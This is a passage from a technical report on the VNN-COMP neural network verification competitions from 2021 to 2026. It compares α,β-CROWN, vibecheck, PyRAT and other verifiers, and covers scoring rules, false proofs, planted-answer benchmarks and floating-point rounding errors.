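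Ladner and colleagues credit the α,β-CROWN team with proposing seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, one of them with collaborators. α,β-CROWN had the top score on the other 17 and on four of its team's seven. On the remaining three, it lost 150 points for one wrong answer on SoundnessBench, found one violation fewer than vibecheck on TinyImageNet, and finished behind ACT, whose result of 200 is doubtful, on ViT.

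The seven benchmarks from α,β-CROWN's own team increased its lead over most rivals. It led PyRAT by an average of 37.6 points per benchmark on those seven and 15.7 on the others, and NeuralSAT by 41.6 and 19.3. The team may have designed its benchmarks around problems α,β-CROWN handles well, or they may be harder and so separate the tools more. Without them, the top four would finish in the same order: α,β-CROWN with 1,700 points, vibecheck with 1,632, PyRAT with 1,433 and NeuralSAT with 1,373.

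Other teams did less well that year on benchmarks they had proposed. The CORA team, from the Technical University of Munich, came eighth on its own image benchmark. NeuralSAT tied for third on relusplitter, which a member of its team had helped create.

### Independent tests and portfolios

Tests by researchers outside the competing teams can show how verifiers perform without their developers' settings. For example, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compared CPU-based and GPU-based verifiers on local robustness for 79 networks and found that no single verifier was best on every instance. Some verifiers solved problems that others missed, so a *portfolio* of verifiers, from which a user picks one or runs several, could do better than any single verifier in it.

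They measured each verifier's contribution partly with the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average number of instances a verifier adds to a portfolio when the verifiers join in random order. Suppose A solves 100 instances and B solves 90, 80 of which A also solves. A adds 100 if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so its value is 60. B's is (90 + 10)/2 = 50. The values add up to the 110 instances the two solve together. A verifier that solves few instances can still have a high value if no other verifier solves them.

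In the 2026 competition, a portfolio had less to gain. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, so perfect selection could have added at most 209 correct answers, or 6.6% more. Of these, 77 are ViT instances that only ACT may have settled. Outside ViT, the published totals guarantee only one more answer, the extra violation on TinyImageNet. The true gain could be larger, because two tools with similar totals may settle different instances.

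This is consistent with the finding of König and colleagues, who tested older verifiers without settings chosen by the developers for each benchmark. The leading competition tools are also partly portfolios. α,β-CROWN can use branch and bound, cutting planes or a MILP solver, and PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones. In 2021 Marabou ran a MILP solver on some of its processor cores and a different complete method on the rest. The scores of individual tools therefore already include much of the benefit of combining methods.

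A user still has to choose among these methods for a new network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) cites several studies of this problem by Holger Hoos and his co-authors. One combines a portfolio of MILP solvers with automatic configuration, in which a program searches for good settings. Another, by Konstantin Kaulen and Hoos in 2026, applies automatic configuration to α,β-CROWN. A 2025 study by Kaulen, Matthias König and Hoos examines when to stop a branch-and-bound run before its time limit.

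## Wrong answers, counterexamples and rounding errors

All the scores compared so far depend on the verifiers' answers being right. A bug can make a verifier report a proof that does not exist, and the faulty verifier then looks stronger than a correct one because it settles instances on which its rivals run out of time. The organisers usually can't look up the right answer, because most benchmarks consist of trained networks whose behaviour nobody knows in advance, and settling the hardest instances would take a better verifier than any in the competition.

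Anyone can check a reported violation by running the violating input through the network. A reported proof is harder to check because it may depend on thousands of subproblems, and the tool outputs only "unsat".

### How the organisers settle disagreements

In 2021 tools did not have to supply the input behind a reported violation, so the organisers could only compare verdicts. Bak and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. Under majority voting, the most common answer counted as correct. Under "odd one out", which they used for the published benchmark scores, an answer counted as wrong only if a single tool contradicted all the others. If only two tools answered and they disagreed, the instance did not count. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that either method could penalise a tool that was right.

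A tool lost 100 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one. The organisers counted 26 mismatches for Marabou, 14 for Debona, 12 for NNV, five for NV.jl and one for Venus2. They counted none for ERAN or α,β-CROWN.

All of Marabou's mismatches were on verivital. Its 34 correct answers there earned 340 points, but its total was −2,260, a difference equal to 26 penalties of 100 points each. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 instances, with 53 proofs and seven violations. Marabou also found seven violations but had only 27 accepted proofs, so it must have reported violations on the 26 other instances where α,β-CROWN reported proofs. Checking a concrete input would have resolved each disagreement.

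Since 2022, a tool that reports a violation has had to supply the input that causes it. According to Müller and colleagues, the report counts as correct if and only if that input is a valid counterexample, so one valid counterexample is enough to show that a claimed proof is wrong, however many tools claim one. The penalty for a wrong answer has been 150 points since 2023, which cancels 15 correct answers.

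However, the penalty is limited because a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. A tool that would otherwise score zero on a benchmark therefore loses nothing by guessing. In 2026, a program that always answered "verified" would have scored 100% on the four regular benchmarks where no tool found a violation. It would also have scored 73% on LinearizeNN, which has one violation among 60 instances, and about 4% on MetaRoom, a benchmark about camera movement. Its total of about 477 points would have beaten SobolBox's 450.8. People would quickly notice such a program, but they might not notice a bug that had the same effect in a verifier on one benchmark.

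### What counts as a valid counterexample

A counterexample file should contain both an input and the network's output for it. In 2024 some files lacked the output or gave one that differed from the organisers' own calculation. Brix and colleagues report that the rules were ambiguous on this point, so the organisers ignored the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

Earlier competitions also allowed inputs and outputs to miss their limits by a small amount, because computers round numbers. This tolerance could change the problem. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and the property is that the output stays below 1.00005 for any input between 0 and 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, 1.0001 would pass as a counterexample. The organisers would then have to accept both a correct proof of the property and a "valid" violation of it.

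In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They run each submitted input through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and Ladner and colleagues describe three possible outcomes:

- If the input meets the specification exactly and the computed output violates the property, the tool earns 10 points. Any tool that answered "verified" loses 150.
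- If the input meets the specification exactly but the output satisfies the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns 10 points. Tools that answered "verified" are not penalised.
- Otherwise the answer is incorrect, and the tool that gave it loses 150 points.

Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points when the output is very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds numbers, so its result on a borderline input, though reproducible, may differ from the exact mathematical answer.

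### Reading the error counts

The 2026 figures combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so they do not measure how often a tool's proofs were false.

| Tool, 2026 | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) and 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), MalBeWare (2), ACAS Xu (1), cersyve (1) |
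| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | dist_shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's author blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. The numbers fit this explanation, since safeNLP has 662 known violations and Agate received 661 penalties there. If all 661 inputs had been valid, Agate would have matched SuperSimple's 76.2% on safeNLP instead of scoring zero.

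NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT because of its errors on safeNLP. Its 963 correct answers there were worth 9,630 points, but 86 penalties lost it 12,900. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2% on the benchmark and 1,814.7 points overall, just ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6. The published totals do not show whether the 86 answers were false proofs or unusable counterexamples. The difference matters to users because a false proof could hide a dangerous fault, while an unusable counterexample mostly wastes time.

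### False proofs that nobody refutes

In 2021, NNV had 16 accepted proofs on oval21, while the best verifiers had 12. Its score implies that it also received two penalties. The 16 proofs were accepted because no tool found a counterexample, which is weak evidence that they were valid.

A clearer case came in 2023, when Marabou reported that all the properties in the ViT benchmark held. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that no participant could falsify any of them, so no result contradicted Marabou's. The α,β-CROWN team later discovered that Marabou's answers were unsound. Marabou had encoded the problem for Gurobi, which could report that there was no counterexample when there should have been one. According to Brix and colleagues, the Marabou team was still investigating the problem in 2024. The organisers kept ViT in the competition, and ACT's 200 unrefuted answers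 in 2026 could also be unsound.

### Benchmarks with planted answers

Two benchmarks in 2026 address this problem by including instances whose answers their creators know. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU from logic formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Of its 100 formulas, 50 can be satisfied by some assignment of true and false to their variables, and 50 cannot. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, and a counterexample to the property is an assignment that satisfies the formula.

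The encoding uses one neuron per clause and two per variable. One way to do this is to let 0 mean false and 1 mean true. For the clause "a or not b or c", the neuron

ReLU(b − a − c)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting all such neurons from 1 gives a first output that reaches 1 only when every clause is true. A second output has to rule out values between 0 and 1. For each variable x, it can add

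ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly.

SoundnessBench hides counterexamples in trained networks. Most verifiers begin with an attack, so an easily found counterexample would never test their proofs. Zhou and colleagues chose random inputs and, for half of them, picked a point near the edge of the permitted region around the input. They trained each network to misclassify those points while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept a counterexample only if neither a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each nor AutoAttack, a collection of other attacks, could find it. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

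The hidden counterexamples lie very close to correctly classified inputs. In one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the average distance was 0.00026. A cube extending that far in every direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the region, so random sampling has practically no chance of hitting it.

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds per instance. They found false proofs from three of the four tools:

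- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" ten false properties of networks with average-pooling layers when they split neurons. When they split the input region instead, α,β-CROWN gave seven false proofs and NeuralSAT four.
- The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, ten on a network with tanh neurons and 19 on vision transformers. Its developers suspected the interaction with Gurobi but had not found the exact cause.
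- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, although neither supported the vision transformers.

The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if each step were as long as the window, so that neighbouring windows never overlapped. When a network's windows did overlap, the bounds were for a different network, and the library gave no warning. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

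This bug also shows a weakness in comparing verdicts, because two tools that share a library can make the same mistake and, under majority voting, could outvote a correct tool. Agreement is better evidence when the tools share little code. A clean result on SoundnessBench is also limited, since it covers only the types of network in the benchmark. The version of α,β-CROWN entered in the 2024 competition had the pooling bug but gave no false proofs on the other networks.

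The competition's first version of SoundnessBench was easy to cheat on. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every instance had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid being caught giving a wrong answer by never answering "verified" on that benchmark. The 2026 version also has true properties, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations and vibecheck found 39, while SuperSimple's basic PGD attack found none. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may have helped it prepare its attack.

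Scoring in 2026 still relied on counterexamples from the tools, even where the benchmark's creators knew the answers. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore using known answers as the ground truth.

### Rounding errors

A verifier can contain no programming mistakes and still be wrong about the network that a computer runs. The usual 32-bit numbers have about seven significant decimal digits, so adding a small number to a very large one can lose the small one completely. Consider a network that computes

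g(x) = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic, g(x) = x, so g is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and g returns 0 for every x in that range. A proof that the exact function satisfies this property would be correct, but the running program violates it.

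Rounding can also affect the verifier's own calculations. If the true lower bound is −0.000001 and the verifier computes 0.000001, it reports the property as proved, although the correct bound would not prove it.

Researchers have exploited both kinds of error. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT published counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness results, and built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a complete verifier computed. They also used rounding to hide a backdoor, a deliberately planted fault, from the verifier. A tiny change to the network's weights stopped this attack, but they expected that others were possible.

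Of the tools in the 2021 competition, Bak and colleagues listed only ERAN as sound with respect to rounding. ERAN had no mismatches, but neither did α,β-CROWN, OVAL or VeriNet, which used ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Debona, the only tool listed as using just 32-bit numbers, had 14 mismatches. NNV used 64-bit numbers and still had 12, so precision alone does not explain the mismatches. Bak and colleagues left their causes to a follow-up study.

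The scoring rules have never directly rewarded sound rounding. In 2021 and 2022 the speed bonus put it at a disadvantage, because sound arithmetic was slower. Sound rounding could help a tool's score only by avoiding the penalty for a false proof, and a false proof caused by rounding is hard to expose. The violation may be tiny and lie in a region that attacks cannot find, like the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench. Under the 2026 rules, a tool is also not penalized if the counterexample violates the property only within the output tolerance.

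The verifiers' designs are consistent with these incentives. The competition description of ETH's next entry, MN-BaB, does not claim sound rounding. PyRAT's team claimed it in 2026, but only for CPU calculations. By then PyRAT had moved from a machine without a graphics processor to one with an A10G.

### Proofs that another program can check

A more complete remedy would be for the verifier to output its proof, so that a small, independent program could check it. Branch and bound already produces the list of splits and the multipliers that give each final subproblem's lower bound, which are most of what such a proof needs. For the small network f, a proof could split on the first neuron and show that f is at least 0 in both cases. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that the inequalities prove the bound in each case. This check would not depend on how the verifier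 found the splits or the multipliers, and it could use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

Proof size is an obstacle. β-CROWN's search on the Base network averaged 208,000 subproblems, and about half the subproblems in such a search are final. Storing one number for each of the network's 3,172 ReLUs in every final subproblem would take about 330 million numbers for an average property. Cutting planes could make proofs much smaller by reducing the number of subproblems, but the checker would then have to verify the cuts too.

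Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for producing proofs in 2022. Zhou and colleagues point out that such methods apply to a particular verifier and cannot test most of the others. Tobias Ladner and Haoze Wu, two of the 2026 organisers, co-wrote a 2025 paper on proofs for verifiers that simplify the network first. In 2026, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team published work with Matthew Dwyer on generating and checking proofs.

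The 2026 competition did not require proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. Requiring proofs would let the organisers reject an unsupported "verified" answer even when no tool could find a counterexample. A proof about the exact function would still not cover a case like g, where the fault appears only when the computer rounds, so the proof would also have to account for the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network.

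## α,β-CROWN and its rivals from 2023 to 2026

α,β-CROWN came first in every edition from 2023 to 2026, as it had in 2021 and 2022. Its lead was widest in 2023. By 2026 it was only 65.4 points ahead of vibecheck, a verifier that a two-person team had built in two months with an AI coding tool.

From 2024 on, the scores in the table are for the regular track, and the figure after the plus sign is the number of benchmarks in the extended track. The last column shows the margin divided by the number of benchmarks used to calculate it, so that the years can be compared. For 2025, the table gives only the ranking.

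| Year | Teams | Scored benchmarks | First | Second | Third | Margin, first to second | Margin per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 10 | α,β-CROWN, 930.9 | Marabou, 594.1 | PyRAT, 585.5 | 336.8 | 33.7 |
| 2024 | 8 | 12 + 8 | α,β-CROWN, 1,200.0 | PyRAT, 1,000.8 | Marabou, 751.0 | 199.2 | 16.6 |
| 2025 | 8 | 16 + 9 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | – | – |
| 2026 | 11 | 24 + 6 | α,β-CROWN, 2,344.0 | vibecheck, 2,278.6 | PyRAT, 1,813.6 | 65.4 | 2.7 |

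One of the eight teams in 2025 withdrew during the evaluation, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 11 teams in 2026 entered 13 tools because Stony Brook and Vanderbilt each entered two. For comparison, α,β-CROWN's margin per benchmark was 9.3 points in 2021 and 19.8 in 2022.

### The closest rivals leave

α,β-CROWN's lead grew in 2023 partly because MN-BaB and VeriNet, second and third in 2022, did not compete. Neither is among the seven tools in Brix and colleagues' report on 2023. The results for 2024, 2025 and 2026 include no ETH tool either, so MN-BaB's second place in 2022 is still ETH's most recent ranking.

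Other teams continued to use some of ETH's methods. On the ViT benchmark, Marabou computed DeepPoly-style bounds before calling a solver. The nnenum team added similar bounds in 2023, and the developers of Bright cite DeepPoly, α-CROWN and β-CROWN as the basis of their bounds.

The places behind α,β-CROWN in 2023 were close, and errors decided them. Marabou came second, 8.6 points ahead of PyRAT and 47.1 ahead of NeuralSAT. Marabou's unsound answers on ViT, which nobody refuted at the time, appear to have earned it 100 points, without which it would have come fourth. NeuralSAT received 35 penalties, all because it misparsed the constraints of the nn4sys benchmark, and a score of 48% on that benchmark would have lifted it to second.

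In their report on the 2024 competition, Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers penalised NeuralSAT 281 times and CORA 101 times for correct results in an unexpected format. Based on the published totals, if all these answers had counted, NeuralSAT would have scored about 725 points instead of 0, and CORA about 446 instead of 251.7. NeuralSAT would then have come fourth, just behind Marabou.

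None of these corrections puts α,β-CROWN's first place in doubt. In 2024 it had the top score, alone or tied, on all 12 regular benchmarks. It led PyRAT, which ran without a GPU that year, by 199 points, and about 166 of those came from three of the benchmarks, CIFAR100, TinyImageNet and NN4Sys.

### How the main rivals work

*Marabou*, from Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has the least in common with α,β-CROWN. Its team includes Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. Marabou treats verification as a search for values that satisfy a set of constraints, and it uses an optimisation procedure that Haoze Wu and colleagues published in 2022. The procedure takes a solution of the relaxed problem and adds up how far each neuron is from satisfying its ReLU constraint, a total called the "sum of infeasibilities".

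For the small network f, the relaxation lets the first neuron output 0.5 instead of 0 at x = 0, so the sum of infeasibilities there is 0.5. Marabou tries to reduce the sum to zero, which would give a real counterexample. If it can't, it splits the problem into cases and divides them among processor cores.

Marabou worked much better on small networks than on large ones. In 2024 it settled 179 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. On CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet it found nearly as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 117 and 131. Marabou does not appear in the results for 2025 or 2026.

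*PyRAT* carries sets of possible values forward from the inputs, whereas CROWN works backwards from the output. The sets are mostly *zonotopes*, which write every value in the network as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For f, let the unknown e stand for the input x. The usual zonotope for a ReLU encloses it between two parallel lines and adds a new unknown for the position between them:

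ReLU(x) = e/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4,

ReLU(−x) = −e/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4.

Substituting these into f = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives

f = (e₂ − e₁)/4,

so f lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The terms in e cancel because both neurons refer to the same unknown. The lower limit equals α-CROWN's best bound, since parallel lines amount to a slope of 1/2, which happens to be the best slope for f. On other networks a slope fixed in this way can be worse than an optimised one.

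In 2023, PyRAT's team described it as splitting only inputs, but by 2025 it also split ReLUs. Its score on NN4Sys rose from 27.3% in 2024 to 84.0% in 2026, after it moved to a GPU machine. The team does not say how much of the increase came from the hardware.

*CORA* also uses zonotopes and processes them in batches on a GPU. It splits inputs and neurons at the same time, and it uses the unsafe outputs to narrow down the inputs that could cause them. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5, and an output of −1 or less violates the property. A violation is possible only if x − 0.5 is at most −1, so CORA can discard every input above −0.5, three quarters of the interval, without splitting it.

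The α,β-CROWN team added a related step called Clip-and-Verify in 2025. It removes the parts of a subproblem that the bounds already prove safe and tightens the limits on the neurons' values in what remains. The team reports that this can cut both problem size and total running time by more than half for neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a control system is stable.

CORA came fourth in 2025 and sixth in 2026. It solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2026 but timed out on every instance of CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, so its refinement was not enough for large image classifiers.

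*NeuralSAT* is closest to α,β-CROWN. It treats the state of each ReLU as a variable that is either true or false, and searches through the states with *clause learning*, a technique from logic solvers:

1. NeuralSAT chooses a state for one neuron, active or inactive.
2. It computes bounds for the network with all the states chosen so far.
3. If the bounds rule out a violation, it records a clause, a rule that excludes the combination of states responsible.
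4. It goes back to an earlier choice and continues, applying all the clauses it has recorded.

For example, if no violation is possible with neurons 3 and 8 both active, the clause is "3 is inactive or 8 is inactive". Whenever NeuralSAT later makes neuron 3 active, it can set neuron 8 to inactive and skip the case where both are active. The BICCOS cut a₃ + a₈ ≤ 1 in α,β-CROWN encodes the same fact, but α,β-CROWN uses it to tighten the bounds.

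NeuralSAT's use of auto_LiRPA, the α,β-CROWN team's library, probably helps to explain its results on image classifiers, where it has done better than PyRAT:

| Proofs | CIFAR100, 2024 | TinyImageNet, 2024 | CIFAR100, 2026 | TinyImageNet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 117 | 131 | 127 | 139 |
| NeuralSAT | 89 | 95 | 104 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 67 | 48 | 88 | 75 |

α,β-CROWN still proved many more properties than NeuralSAT, so the library cannot account for all of its strength.

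### How far the designs have converged

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools of 2026, like those of 2025, combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. The organisers wrote in 2023 and 2024 that the best tools seemed to be converging on this design.

In those earlier years, the description fitted the winner better than the tools ranked below it. Marabou and PyRAT took second and third place between them in both years, and both ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. PyRAT came third on the same type of machine in 2025. In 2026, the top eight tools all ran on the GPU machine, although NNV, in fifth place, uses the GPU for only one of its methods.

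The convergence is also incomplete. PyRAT and CORA share the GPU and the splitting with α,β-CROWN, but they still compute their bounds with zonotopes.

### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They call vibecheck "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI model what to write. Bak described the experience in a July 2026 blog post, "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding".

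Most of vibecheck's parts have published precedents. In Ladner and colleagues' report, the team lists bound propagation, zonotopes, a MILP solver, slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN, and star sets, which nnenum also uses. A star set uses explicit linear constraints to describe a layer's possible values, so it can be more precise than a zonotope but takes more computation. The only part the team thinks may be new is its branch-and-bound solver for the GPU.

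In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, vibecheck settled 3,108, and PyRAT settled 2,679. α,β-CROWN found 35 more proofs and 21 more violations than vibecheck. The two tied on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The table shows the other 11, with proofs and violations counted together.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN's answers | Vibecheck's answers | α,β-CROWN's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
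| Traffic signs | 36 | 22 | 38.9 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 38 | 33 | 13.2 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 16 | 11.1 |
| ViT | 123 | 111 | 6.0 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 184 | 5.2 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 66 | 64 | 3.0 |
| ml4acopf | 68 | 66 | 2.9 |
| MalBeWare | 150 | 148 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR100 | 160 | 158 | 1.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 177 | 178 | −0.6 |
| SoundnessBench | 59 | 53 | −17.0 |

Two benchmarks largely determined the size of α,β-CROWN's 65.4-point lead. The traffic-sign benchmark contributed 38.9 of those points. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer. If it had answered "unknown" instead, it would have won that benchmark and led overall by about 93 points.

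In the extended track, α,β-CROWN scored 600.0 and vibecheck 574.0. Nearly all of the gap came from a new benchmark, isomorphic_acasxu, which is available only in VNN-LIB 2.0. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 of its instances, PyRAT 40 and vibecheck 38.

### What the narrow margin shows

Vibecheck's result is strong evidence that α,β-CROWN's advantage does not depend on secret knowledge or years of accumulated code. The papers, the older verifiers and most of the benchmarks were public, and in two months an experienced developer with an AI tool could turn them into a verifier nearly as strong as α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck finished 465 points ahead of PyRAT, which had competed since 2023.

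The result is much weaker evidence of what an AI tool could do without an expert. Bak wrote nnenum and had long been an organiser of the competition, so he knew the methods and the test problems well. Vibecheck also came after other researchers had found which ideas work, and building on optimised slopes is easier than discovering that they can replace a linear-programming solver.

Familiar benchmarks may have helped vibecheck too. At least 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks have the year of an earlier edition in their names, so a developer could test each change to the code on similar instances. But vibecheck also did well on Challenging Certified Training, which was new in 2026. It settled 33 of its 60 instances, compared with 20 for NeuralSAT and 16 for PyRAT, so tuning to old problems is unlikely to explain vibecheck's second place.

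The scores don't show all of the remaining difference between the two tools. On ten of the 13 tied benchmarks, both tools settled every instance, so a stronger verifier could not have scored higher. Speed also no longer earns points. On the first ten ACAS Xu instances, vibecheck took 3.3 to 3.9 seconds each and α,β-CROWN took 1.5 to 2.4. PyRAT was faster than both, at 1.1 to 2.1 seconds.

The field as a whole had not caught up either. α,β-CROWN led PyRAT by 34.5 points per benchmark in 2023, 16.6 in 2024 and 22.1 in 2026. The set of benchmarks changed over those years, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the close finish in 2026 was due to one new entry.

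The organisers recorded no wrong answers from vibecheck in either track. This is encouraging for a program largely written by an AI model, but one competition is not enough to rule out errors in the code.

### What kept α,β-CROWN ahead

The α,β-CROWN team made substantial additions in each of the three years after ETH's last entry. It added GenBaB in 2023; BICCOS, improved input splitting and better use of time and GPUs in 2024; and Clip-and-Verify in 2025. The team listed the same seven building blocks in its 2026 description as in its 2024 one, so the 2026 entry may have relied more on refinement than on new methods.

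Rivals can now solve problems that only α,β-CROWN could solve before. In 2024 it was the only tool to settle five of the 18 VGGNet16 instances, and four of those took it more than 1,000 seconds each. In 2026 vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each settled at least 15.

The team has also kept experienced people as its membership changed. Huan Zhang co-led it every year from 2023 to 2026, first with Linyi Li, then with Zhouxing Shi and then with Xiangru Zhong. Zhong had joined the 2023 team from Sun Yat-sen University and later became its student lead at Illinois. By 2026 the team had nine members, all at Illinois, and credited five more people with work on the verifier.

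Support for many kinds of network mattered most in 2023, when α,β-CROWN entered all ten scored benchmarks, Marabou nine, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT eight each. Skipped benchmarks explain part of α,β-CROWN's lead, but it was also well ahead on the problems its rivals attempted. Averaged over the benchmarks each tool entered, α,β-CROWN scored 93.1, PyRAT 73.2, NeuralSAT 68.4 and Marabou 66.0. Broad coverage is no longer unusual, since vibecheck, PyRAT and Vanderbilt's new tool n2v also entered every benchmark in 2026.

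Much of α,β-CROWN's coverage comes from the auto_LiRPA library, since every method built on it can use each operation the developers add. The library is public, so rivals such as NeuralSAT benefit too. An improvement to the basic bounds can therefore raise several tools' scores at once, and the α,β-CROWN team has to find its advantage in the search built on top of those bounds.

α,β-CROWN also has users outside the competition. Kaulen, for example, used it as a measuring instrument in his research on training robust classifiers. MathWorks, which helped to pay for the 2026 competition's computing, has adopted α,β-CROWN in MATLAB, its software for engineers and scientists. The team publishes its competition entries separately and recommends them only for reproducing the results, so most users run a somewhat different version from the one that won.
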